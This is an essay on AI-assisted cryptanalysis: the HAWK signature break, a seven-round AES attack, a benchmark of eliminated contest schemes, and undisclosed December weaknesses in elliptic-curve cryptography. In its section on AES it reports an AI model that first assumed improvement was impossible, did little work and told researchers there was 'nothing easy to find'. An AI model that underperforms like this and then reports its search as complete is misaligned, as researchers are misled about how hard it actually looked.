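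A 2017 paper reported that a quantum method for finding two inputs with the same hash beat ordinary computers when measured by time multiplied by memory. For a 256-bit hash, the reported exponent was about 123 bits, against 128 for the ordinary attack. Bernstein found a calculation error. The correct figure was about 133, so the quantum method was worse than the ordinary attack.

The first four mistakes made attacks look stronger than they were, but the fifth made one look weaker. In 2019 three researchers studied a quantum attack on a structured lattice problem. They expected it not to overtake a standard attack until the lattices reached a size of about 6,000, which they called "reassuring". Two years later they corrected the figure to 2,000 because a team of six had discovered a sign error. Anyone who had used the first figure to choose a key size would have overestimated the margin by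 a factor of three.

An error that survives for two years suggests that few readers redid the calculation. That matters for Green's study, because a paper is good evidence of scrutiny only if other people have checked it. Bernstein and Chou call the current ways of catching such errors "informal and haphazard" and presume that the known error rate understates the true rate.

Errors matter more as a problem becomes more stable. If five real improvements and five mistaken ones are announced in a decade, half of the announcements are correct. If real improvements then fall to one a decade while mistakes continue at the same rate, only one announcement in six is correct. Readers sensibly become sceptical of any reported advance and could dismiss a real one.

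The best known attacks usually rely on conjectures and experiments, so proof can't settle how much computation they need. Bernstein and Chou wrote software that requires researchers to specify an attack completely, along with its predicted amount of computation and chance of success, and then runs it on small examples to check the predictions. They found that earlier analyses of attacks on McEliece had left out overheads totaling roughly ten bits. NIST had estimated that brute force against AES-128 takes 2¹⁴³ operations and used that number as the minimum level for its post-quantum contest, but Bernstein and Chou found a simple attack that takes a median of fewer than 2^141.89 operations, less than half NIST's estimate.

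### The preprint that people took for a break of ECDSA

ECDSA is the standard signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. On 24 November 2026, Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University posted ePrint paper 2026/3020, about solving discrete logarithms in subexponential time. Posts saying that ECDSA was broken soon spread on social media.

The paper grew out of a discovery about 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a computer-checked proof that 3-SAT doesn't need exponential time. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had relied on. Cryptographers can translate a discrete logarithm into a 3-SAT puzzle, so a faster method for 3-SAT can be applied to discrete logarithms. At the end of October, a group in Bochum used this to give a randomized method for elliptic curves. Liu and his colleagues gave one without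 random choices, assuming a construction from OpenAI's work.

In theory this is a big change. The best known attack on general curves over prime fields had been exponential since 1985, and it still was at Green's data cutoff on 9 October. But *subexponential* only means that the bits of work eventually grow more slowly than the key length. It doesn't specify how long the key has to be before the new method takes less work.

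The Bochum attack on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms appears to beat the old attack only for extremely long keys. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, it takes 2^(*C* × *b*/(log *b*)^(1/4)) steps for a *b*-bit curve, where *C* is an unstated constant. If *C* were 1 and the logarithm natural, P-256 would take about 2¹⁶⁷ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the old attack, and the new method would be faster only for keys longer than about 8.9 million bits. If *C* were 2, the keys would need about 10¹¹¹ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

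Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per variable. The running time it guarantees beats trying every possibility only when the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for anyone to write down. Their result concerns the logic puzzle and limits only what this proof guarantees, so a better method might still exist.

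Satoru Kanno, an executive at the Japanese company GMO Connect, read the whole Zhejiang paper and applied its procedure to P-256. One stage alone would take far more work than the old attack, so he saw no reason to change the 128-bit estimate. He cautioned that neither he nor Liu's team had evaluated whether that stage could be done faster another way. Liu and his colleagues also report that a computer has checked all their theorems, but Kanno couldn't find a public proof that covers them all. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still lists square-root methods as the best known attacks on elliptic curves using ordinary computers.

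The preprint therefore doesn't threaten keys in use, but those keys may still be at risk, because the weakness that Schneier heard about in December seems to be something else. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. The algorithm would still take exponential time, but P-256 would drop from 128 bits of security to about 85, and a curve would need 384 bits to get back to 128. Cook roughly estimates that breaking one key would cost $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion.

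The rumoured figure of 85 bits matches an earlier result. In 2013 Bernstein and Lange found that the exponent for elliptic curves falls from *N*/2 to *N*/3 if an enormous amount of preparatory computing is not counted. They stressed that this was no threat, since an attacker who had to do the preparation would need much more than 2¹²⁸ steps. The match may be a coincidence, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the recent discovery is new. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h asks whether the new attack also needs a giant table computed in advance. If it does, 85 bits could describe only the work left after building the table, and the first key would cost far more than Cook's estimate.

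## What AI systems have found, and what a research-year costs in AI time

Green's study, *How hard have we looked?*, also expresses past research as a monetary cost. Its abstract presents the history of published cryptanalysis as "inference budgets under stated productivity assumptions". The inference budget for lattices is what it would cost to have AI models do as much research as people have published on them, if the models are as productive as the study assumes.

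### The price of a repeat

In its simplest form, a conversion of this kind is

budget = *E* × *d* × *c*

where *E* is the number of research-allocation years spent on a problem, *d* is the number of days an AI agent needs to match one such year, and *c* is the cost of running the agent for a day. An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the answer is. Take a problem with 1,000 research-allocation years, and assume that an agent needs 250 days to match each one and costs $500 a day. The budget is then $125 million. If the researchers really spent half their time on teaching and administration, there is only half as much work to match, and the budget falls to $62.5 million. If an agent's day is worth only a tenth of a researcher's, the original figure rises to $1.25 billion.

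The conversion doesn't change how two problems compare, as long as *d* and *c* are the same for both. Lattices have about 1.7 times as many research-allocation years as ECDLP, so repeating the work on them would cost about 1.7 times as much. The conversion does give a sense of scale, because many companies and governments could afford $125 million, but none could hire enough cryptographers to do a thousand years of work by next summer.

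Spending this budget may not produce a break, since the original researchers did the same amount of work without finding a practical attack. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a practical attack was 50% likely to exist and the work so far had a 50% chance of finding it. The failure to find one lowers the probability that it exists to 33%. If the AI models explore new ideas, so that their repeat also has a 50% chance of finding any attack that exists, the $125 million buys a 17% chance of a break. A second repeat adds about 8 percentage points and a third about 4, but however much is spent, the total can't exceed 33%, the probability that there is an attack to find. If the models mostly retrace what people have already tried, even the first repeat has little chance of finding one.

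A break can also cost far less than a repeat. An attacker doesn't have to redo the literature and can start by reading it.

### What a day of AI research is worth

The conversion treats AI productivity as a single number, but a model may be far better at one part of a research project than at another. In July, Green compared working with AI models to wading into a pond whose bottom suddenly falls away, because a model that has helped with one step can be no help with the next. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts to monitor a long computation but only 25% of its attempts to write fast code for one. If someone repeats each task until it succeeds, a monitoring task takes 1.25 attempts on average and a coding task takes four. At the same price per attempt, a finished coding task costs about three times as much.

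An inference budget can also go out of date quickly. In the same post, Green reported measurable progress within five months on problems he had given the models. If an agent's success rate rose from 25% to 50% in that time (again invented figures), a budget based on the earlier rate would be twice as large as needed, even if the price of running the models stayed the same.

A year of research also differs from a collection of separate short tasks because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an attack might need five steps in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If someone notices each failure immediately and has the step redone, the attack takes ten step attempts on average. If mistakes become visible only at the end, it takes an average of 32 complete runs, or 160 step attempts, which is 16 times as many.

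Running more copies of a model doesn't add effort in proportion either, since the copies may have the same ideas. In a benchmark test this summer, two Anthropic models working separately found the same break of the cipher SpoC. Some duplication is useful, though. In the HAWK project, one agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible, and another working on the same idea found a way to use it. Human researchers also repeat one another's work, so an inference budget is misleading only if the models duplicate work much more or much less than people did.

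### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Leo Ducas was on the international team that designed it, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In 2022 NIST asked for additional post-quantum signature schemes, and HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third.

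In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. Finding, developing and verifying it took about 60 hours, and the company estimates that this cost about $100,000 at the prices it charges developers. The person running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how the agents should keep track of their ideas.

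Published accounts of the damage differ. The simplest is that HAWK lost half its strength, which describes how the work of the attack grows with the size of the key, not the loss at any particular size. Designers would have to double HAWK's keys to get back the security they thought they had. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers released as a challenge, the work fell from 64 bits to 38, a loss of 41%. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) takes its figures for the larger HAWK-512 from an appendix to Anthropic's paper, where the security falls from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81.

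The figure for HAWK-256 is the most reliable because the attack has been run. It recovered a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). At the same speed per operation, the old attack would have taken that server about 28,000 years, and recovering a HAWK-512 key would take it billions of years even at the speculative 81 bits. The Hacker News (2026) describes both larger sizes as still impractical to attack.

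The attack seems to have ended HAWK's candidacy anyway. Green thought this very likely the day after the announcement, because HAWK's appeal was its efficiency and doubling the keys would remove most of it. SC Media still described the scheme as a candidate at the time. By 22 October, Birch (2026) had reported in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the designers had confirmed the finding and withdrawn HAWK from NIST's process.

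Neither the 60 hours nor the two years measures effort, because several agents worked at once during the 60 hours, and nobody has said how many hours the reviewers spent on HAWK during the two years. The methods used in the attack are better evidence that HAWK had received little scrutiny. Green writes that the attack invents no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools that were already available. Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK would be weaker under a certain condition but left open whether the condition held, and apparently nobody had answered that obvious question in public.

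The large lattice total in Green's count would not have helped anyone foresee the attack on HAWK. HAWK depends on a different lattice problem from the one behind ML-KEM, and most published lattice research provides little information about that problem. The attack also doesn't work on other lattice schemes.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic spent about another $100,000 on AES-128, one of the most closely studied encryption algorithms, and got a much weaker result. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview improved an attack on a version with seven. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type, a gain of about eight to ten bits. It would still take 2⁸⁹ operations, after the victim had encrypted 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Green calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013. Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to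 find a stronger attack, or any attack on full AES, may be more significant than the improvement.

The two results fit the idea that money buys larger gains where people have looked less, but the structure of the schemes could also explain the difference. AES is a deliberately messy symmetric cipher, while HAWK has the clean structure that public-key schemes need, so AES might have held up just as well with half the scrutiny.

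Anthropic's results on other symmetric ciphers are also uneven. LEA is a cipher for small devices, and the best public attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took 2⁸⁶ operations. Mythos Preview found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the full cipher has 11 more rounds. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent. On the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, its improvements were less than tenfold. LEA has probably had far fewer analysts than AES, which would make the large gain on it another sign of thin scrutiny.

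The AES project also shows how an AI search can fail without testing anything. In its first runs, Claude assumed improvement was impossible and did little work. One of its reports said it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher complained to it that models assume the problem is impossible and don't try, Claude came up with new ideas for attacking six rounds. The researcher had to prompt it again to take on seven rounds and to keep looking for something worth publishing. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs could have truthfully reported that a leading AI model had examined AES and found no improvement, but that report would have had almost no value as evidence.

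### Checking the answers

In his July post, Green called verification the bottleneck. He wrote that models are good at producing real results but "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". The attack on HAWK-256 is easy to check because anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers a key. The attack on AES needs far too much computation to run, so people have to check it on paper. Mythos Preview found it in a week. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so they had to learn parts of the field first. Including writing the paper, the human work took several hundred hours.

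An inference budget doesn't include this work. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, nearly half as much again as the AI bill. The work's share of the total cost grows as models become cheaper. Suppose models generate 1,000 plausible improvements to an attack, ten of them are real, and an expert needs two days to judge each of the 1,000. Finding the ten would take 2,000 expert days, or about eight working years, even if running the models were free.

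Machine-checked proofs can reduce the human share of the work. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but Green points out that someone still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. In cryptanalysis this often takes an expert, because a small change in what the attacker is allowed to do can turn an important attack into a trivial one.

Even short results can be hard to check. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) linked to a report that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Two hours later, a reader posted a link to a purported refutation. Anyone could check a proposed key to a modern cipher by testing it on another message, but this text is only two lines of numbers from a 1653 book, so a wrong solution could more easily seem plausible. We also can't infer from the cipher's age how many people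 had seriously tried to solve it.

### Trials on a fixed list of targets

A company that publishes an attack has usually chosen the target, and readers don't learn how many other targets it tried. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), built with researchers at Anthropic, avoids this by publishing its list of targets. The benchmark has 191 tasks. Most are losing candidates from four NIST contests, and about a third are public-key schemes. An AI model has to submit a working program, and the benchmark records a break only if the program succeeds again with fresh random values. No one has to judge an argument, so checking takes almost no effort.

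People had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Each of the five models in the trial broke between 32 and 42 of these. When a model failed, it had typically identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before it had working code. The other 142 schemes had no known practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them (4% to 8%) at full strength. The models broke more of the scaled-down versions, but an AI model had helped to design many of those, and it sometimes introduced flaws that the other models exploited.

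The new results include a break of SpoC that recovers the whole 128-bit key and an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a post-quantum scheme. Some other breaks succeeded because a scheme's specification left out details that mattered for security. Fluri and colleagues note that candidates eliminated early in a contest have often had little attention since, so they may have practical weaknesses that nobody has looked for. The models' successes support this. At least 130 of the 142 schemes withstood each model, but the budgets were modest, so this is only weak evidence that those schemes are sound.

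A benchmark like this gives a rough estimate of *q*, the chance that a search would find an attack if one existed, which a count of papers can't provide. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, or 86%. If it had the same chance with a new scheme and found nothing, a starting probability of 50% that a practical attack exists would fall to about 12%. That 12% is almost certainly too optimistic, because people had already found every attack in the group of 49, and the model may have read about some of them in training. Fluri and colleagues examined records of the models' work and found that many successes went beyond recall, and that the models sometimes reached a known break by another route. But *q* for an attack that has escaped experts for decades must be much lower than 86%.

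Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, set AI agents to work on published constructions and had a human researcher review what they found. The agents had to support every candidate finding with a concrete example that anyone could check. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or didn't deliver what their authors had claimed. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which its user could open to reveal any message. Another was an electronic voting protocol that let voters prove how they had voted, which it was supposed to prevent.

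According to Naskrecki, each failure occurred one level above the hardness assumption meant to support the construction, and nobody solved a hard lattice problem to cause it. Green's study doesn't cover this kind of weakness because it counts the work on each assumption. Thousands of papers on lattices are no evidence that anyone has carefully read a particular voting protocol that uses them. Many published constructions probably get little scrutiny beyond one round of peer review.

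Three other targets yielded no attack, though Naskrecki found that their security guarantees were narrower than a reader might assume. Reporting these results is good practice, but we can't treat eight failures in 11 targets as a failure rate for cryptography in general without knowing how the targets were chosen. An analyst looking for interesting results has good reason to start with constructions that look weak.

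### The lattice papers and the review group

On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. One contains the "galactic" quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of lattices.

The company had sent its results to several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later they published their assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body that reviews cryptanalytic results found by AI systems. The group is one way to address the bottleneck Green described, though it also relied on AI models to help optimise the quantum attack and estimate the resources it would need. On the day the papers came out, Schneier judged from the list of members that the group expected results about public-key cryptography rather than symmetric ciphers.

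Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack of any kind on mainstream systems based on plain lattices. CIRG regards this, along with the supporting papers, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It is better evidence than an intelligence agency's silence, because Anthropic has said that it looked and found nothing. How strong the evidence is still depends on how hard the company looked, and CIRG gives no figure for that. The first AES runs showed that a model can fail after a billion words of work or after almost none.

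Cryptographers had worried for years that the repeating pattern in structured lattices might help an attacker, but they missed a theoretical way to use it that AI work has now found. Separately, researchers have used OpenAI's result on 3-SAT to design slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers. CIRG still recommends moving to the post-quantum standards, at the highest security level each application can support and in combination with schemes based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more designs, even if they are less efficient.

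### Failures and successes that nobody publishes

Anthropic's July announcement reports at least some progress on all seven algorithms it covers. On the benchmark, the models broke 4% to 8% of the full-strength schemes that had no known practical attack. These results are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic counted partial speed-ups and attacks on weakened ciphers as progress, but progress on all seven suggests that the announcement leaves out projects that failed.

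This makes the cost of $100,000 per result hard to interpret as a guide to AI productivity. It covers the two projects that produced the main attacks. If Anthropic had also run nine unsuccessful projects of the same size for each success (an invented figure), the real cost per success would be $1 million, ten times the published figure.

CIRG has urged AI companies to report which attacks they attempted, which systems held up, and how much work went into each one. With that information, Green could add AI work to his count of human effort. He could also measure AI work more precisely than human effort, because companies log exactly how much computation they use on each target, including those where the models found nothing.

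Companies can hide successes as well. In October, Birch followed up on an observation that a list of 376 mathematical papers from OpenAI included none on cryptography. He searched for evidence that AI had made progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and concluded it had made some, "but not yet where it matters most". That was a reasonable conclusion from the public evidence, but by early December it was clear that both OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses they were not publishing.

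### The December announcements

The US government made the first announcement on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that it alone signed, the NSA called the same discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the danger is to information that must stay secret for years, but neither notice gave enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it is. The NSA urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade immediately, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*.

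Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to those standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cautions that some people had been using the word "cracked", which goes beyond anything known.

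If the weakness is in elliptic curves, as the *New York Times* has reported, AI models helped to find in months something that forty years of published work had missed. That would be much stronger evidence of thin scrutiny than the attack on HAWK, because elliptic curves are, by Green's count, among the most heavily studied problems in public-key cryptography. It could also reflect an enormous AI effort. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they haven't said how much computation they used. Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that a well-funded third could have done so too, but they haven't said whether they found the same weakness.

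Outsiders will struggle to find out by repeating the work, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An academic with $100,000 to spend may therefore be unable to buy this kind of research from either company, even if that would cover the cost of inference.

The government may also have slowed the companies' own work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause research in this area, partly because officials feared that China could steal the results. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had agreed. The next day, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports,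 according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

VandeHei also reported that the three companies had told the government they had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. To reach that view, they must have had at least a rough idea of how much a break would require, but none of them has published that figure.

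## What cryptographers expect from more effort

Green's count of research years matters only if the effort spent trying to break a scheme is evidence about its security. Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key cryptography are hard, so people trust a scheme because others have tried to break it and failed. Few people have tried, and AI models can now make far more attempts, perhaps of similar quality. If this argument is right, the least-studied schemes are the most likely to be broken.

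### What failed attacks can show

Almost everyone accepts that hardness is unproved. Hurst (2026) calls it an open question in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, and is excited about AI-assisted mathematics because it can show where confidence is justified and where cryptographers need better designs.

In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that any attack on elliptic curves that only adds points together, without using their coordinates, needs about as many steps as the general attack already takes. The proof does not cover attacks that use the coordinates, as the attacks that ruled out special classes of curve in the 1990s did.

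Reductions also need more checking than they get. Aumasson, who co-designed the BLAKE hash functions, used language models to look for bugs in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, one of the field's main conferences. The models found problems in most of the proofs, even though the papers had already passed peer review. The conclusion of a faulty proof can still be true.

AI might eventually make this argument unnecessary. Goldwasser sees the new tools as a chance to discover "fundamental limits on what is required to break cryptosystems". No one has proved such a limit for factoring, but if someone did, there would be no need to count papers about it.

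For now, people rely on failed attacks as evidence of security, but failed attacks don't make a scheme any stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that the weaknesses they announced in December had been there all along (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). So for years, each failed attack made people more confident in schemes that were already weak.

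That confidence had some basis. A weakness does no harm while no attacker can find it, and the failed attacks showed that people like those who had tried were unlikely to find one. But the failures were evidence about the attackers as well as the scheme, so that evidence lost some of its value when a different kind of attacker arrived.

More attackers of the same kind may add very little. Suppose a practical attack is 50% likely to exist, and that if it does, there is an even chance that finding it takes an idea the whole field lacks. If it doesn't take such an idea, each research team has a 30% chance of finding it. After ten teams have failed, the probability that an attack exists is 34%, and after a thousand it is 33%. If finding the attack never took an idea the whole field lacked, ten failures would have lowered the probability to 3%.

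If AI models have different blind spots from people, their failure to break a scheme could therefore be stronger evidence of security than another failure by people. Valsorda (2026) makes a similar point in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He thinks the "galactic" attack on structured lattices should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because it shows that AI companies are examining them and "this is the best they found". A company could publish a harmless result and withhold a serious one, and Anthropic was withholding something. But Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that their unpublished findings don't affect those standards.

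Goldwasser adds that confidence should also rest on whether systems can evolve in response to new discoveries, which has more to do with engineering than with mathematics. A bank that can replace an algorithm in a week can tolerate more doubt about it than the owner of a satellite can. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in people staying calm.

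### Have too few people looked?

In his July post, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green argued that "there simply have not been enough human beings dedicated to analyzing these problems". He included RSA among these problems, and thought the claim was particularly true of code-based cryptography and even of lattices. He concluded that AI has plenty of room to make progress.

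Green's standard for enough cryptanalysis was being "absolutely certain" that no good attacks remain, which no number of people could provide. A more useful standard is whether anyone has tried the known tools on each scheme. HAWK failed this test, since the attack on it used tools that were already well known. Green later counted about 3,240 people across all the families covered, but the count doesn't show how many would have been enough.

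Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, thinks factoring is different. In a commentary quoted by Schneier, he suggests that AI models get many of their new mathematical results by connecting specialties that no one person knows. If so, their advantage should be largest where people have neglected such connections. Factoring is simple to state and mathematicians have known about it for centuries, so someone who made an advance in an unrelated field would quite likely notice if it applied to factoring. Marlinspike stresses that he is not a mathematician.

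If he is right, counts of papers miss an important kind of scrutiny. A geometer who wonders for an afternoon whether her new theorem helps with factoring, and decides it doesn't, has tested RSA without publishing anything about it. Far fewer people could do the same for an isogeny scheme. The theorem that helped break SIDH was already 14 years old when the scheme appeared.

The history of quantum computing gives Marlinspike's argument mixed support. Pimpale cites Peter Shor's 1994 discovery of an efficient way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer as a precedent for how cryptography can be undermined. Shor built on a quantum algorithm that Daniel Simon had only just found, so someone connected the new tool to factoring almost immediately. But centuries of attention to factoring had not protected it from that tool. "Centuries" overstates the earlier effort a little, because few people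 had a practical reason to factor 600-digit numbers before the 1970s.

By the same reasoning, elliptic curves and lattices would be more exposed than factoring, since even understanding those problems takes some training. It isn't clear from Marlinspike's argument which of the two is more exposed.

### Is AI effort the same kind of effort?

Cook doubted on 28 November that AI's recent successes in mathematics would carry over to cryptanalysis. An attacker needs a new idea, and Cook thought this took more creativity than settling an old question. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not break any encryption. Most mathematicians already believe it, and an attacker whose method depends on a conjecture can assume it is true and see whether the method works.

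Cook offered this as a reason to doubt that an AI company was hiding a way to break public-key cryptography. A week later, two companies confirmed that they were withholding weaknesses. The news didn't refute him outright, because he had been discussing radically better algorithms and nobody has said publicly that the weaknesses amount to that. But the distinction between proving things and attacking things now seems to offer less protection than he hoped. The attack on HAWK succeeded without a fundamentally new idea, and the October result on 3-SAT overturned a widely held belief.

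Green was also cautious about AI creativity. He wrote in July that models were not showing the groundbreaking intuition needed to defeat symmetric ciphers, though they excelled at applying known tools thoroughly. That thoroughness may often be enough to break public-key schemes.

The *New York Times* account of the elliptic-curve weakness fits this. According to Tangermann, the newspaper's sources say that researchers told AI models to probe cryptography now in use, that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. Success with two different models suggests that the discovery wasn't a fluke, but the second success is weaker evidence if OpenAI's researchers had heard that there was something to find. In Anthropic's work on AES, the model's first runs failed partly because it assumed that improvement was impossible, and a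 rumour of success would remove that obstacle.

Anthropic may therefore have already known about the weakness when Schneier linked to Green's site on 15 October. Green's count covers work published up to 9 October, so it could not have included the weakness.

Even if AI effort is as good as human effort, thinly studied schemes won't necessarily be broken first, because that also depends on how likely an attack was to exist before anyone looked. For example, a messy cipher might start with a 5% chance of having a practical attack, and the work so far might have had only a 10% chance of finding it. A mathematically elegant scheme might start with a 60% chance, and the work on it might have had an 80% chance of finding the attack. If neither has been broken, the probability that an attack exists is still about 5% for the cipher, but 23% for the elegant scheme. The elegant scheme is therefore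 still the better target, even though it has been studied much more.

### Muddle and margins

Green, Schneier and Aumasson all expected more effort to weaken public-key schemes more than symmetric ones. In July, Green compared designing a symmetric cipher to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. He doubted that many more "raw intelligence-hours" would make sense of the result. Schneier's reason was that public-key schemes are more mathematical and less muddled, which makes them easier targets.

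Aumasson is the most confident of the three. When a friend asked whether he worried that Anthropic's model could break his hash function BLAKE3, he said no and gave several reasons.

Attackers have little to work with outside the core of a symmetric cipher, because designers can prove that the surrounding construction is sound if the core behaves well. The core has no neat mathematical description. BLAKE3, for example, is essentially a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (which compare two strings of bits position by position). Addition and XOR each spoil any pattern that the other would preserve.

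Aumasson also argues that most attacks on symmetric ciphers are variations on differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker changes the input slightly and looks for statistical patterns in the output. He thinks models are unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack because people have studied this area so thoroughly. This is the weaker part of his case because it again relies on failed human attempts, which may have all overlooked the same kind of attack. In the 1980s, outsiders who judged DES by the attacks they knew had not heard of differential cryptanalysis.

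He adds that cryptanalysis is partly experimental. Cryptanalysts often find statistical biases by running tests, without knowing why the biases exist, and he thinks having to design and interpret these tests makes the task harder for a model. That seems unlikely to hinder agents that can run experiments all day. Anthropic's model found an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds that runs on a desktop computer.

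Aumasson's last reason is that the established ciphers have survived "thousands of hours" of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished. Taken literally, this isn't much, since five thousand hours is two and a half working years for one person, and Twofish's designers spent more than a thousand hours on their own cipher. He probably means far more, but the phrase shows how loosely experts describe the effort their confidence is based on.

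Some symmetric designs are exceptions to his argument. Poseidon, a hash function built for certain cryptographic proofs, has a clean algebraic structure. The hash function VSH uses RSA-like operations, which allowed its designers to prove that finding two inputs with the same hash was hard. But VSH turned out to be unsafe against attackers looking for an input that matches a given hash, and the structure that made the proof possible helped them.

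By mid-October Green seems to have become less confident. Schneier described him as pessimistic about how AI would do against both symmetric and public-key ciphers, but didn't give Green's reasons. In July, Green had already allowed that AI might eventually make real progress on symmetric ciphers by using entirely new techniques.

Schneier is optimistic because cryptographers over-engineer. He wrote in November that they expect breakthroughs and design for them. *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (Schneier, 2018) explains why this takes little extra computation for symmetric ciphers. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an attack but, by his rough estimate, increases the work of encryption by less than a percent.

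The two optimists place different value on security margin. Aumasson's 2019 paper *Too Much Crypto* argued that standard symmetric algorithms use more rounds than they need, and BLAKE3 uses seven rounds, down from ten in its predecessor, BLAKE2s. If AI models turn out to be better at cryptanalysis than Aumasson expects, designs with fewer rounds will have less margin against the improved attacks.

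Study4Pass, a reader of Schneier's October post, asked whether the margin protects against "a genuinely novel attack idea" or mainly against gradual improvements. The reader pointed out that cryptanalysis has tended to advance in jumps, and that the worry about AI is that it will find a shortcut people had assumed was impractical to discover.

Whether longer keys can offset a new attack depends on how the attack's work grows with key length. The general attack on an *N*-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^(*N*/2) steps. A 1,000-fold speedup removes ten bits of security, which designers can restore by adding 20 bits to the curve's length. If a new attack reduces the exponent to *N*/3, as the December weakness is rumoured to do, the curve must be 50% longer. If the new attack runs in polynomial time, longer keys barely help. In the 2018 essay, Schneier writes that doubling the length of a key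 makes Shor's attack only eight times harder. To make it a trillion times harder, an RSA user would have to replace a 2,048-bit key with one of about 20 million bits.

A margin can therefore absorb gradual gains and perhaps one moderate jump, but not a collapse like SIDH's. The rumoured attack on P-256 may be such a moderate jump. At 85 bits, it would still take about 67 million times as much work (26 bits more) as the elliptic-curve record implied by Green's figures. The margin would have protected ordinary users, though perhaps not secrets worth many millions of dollars.

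Over-engineering also has to be deployed to help. Schneier's example of an elliptic-curve key in 2018 was 384 bits long. If an *N*-bit curve provided only *N*/3 bits of security, a curve of that length would still provide 128 bits, but most websites chose 256-bit curves. Clive Robinson objected under the October post that cryptographic systems are "way way more than algorithms", and that even careful designs leak secrets through cheap implementations.

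Schneier had said he was writing up his view in more detail, but the longer article doesn't seem to have appeared by 8 December. *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (Schneier, 2026) had already revisited, in June, his 2010 argument that the mathematics of cryptography greatly favours the defender. His short post of 30 November is the closest thing to a follow-up, and it doesn't answer the reader's question.

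### Young and crowded, old and quiet

In that November post, Schneier also ranked lattices as easier targets than elliptic curves because they are newer. His ranking implies that lattices are the less studied of the two, but Green counted about 1.7 times as much published effort on lattices as on elliptic curves.

| Problem | First proposed for public-key cryptography | Green on the amount of study |
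|---|---|---|
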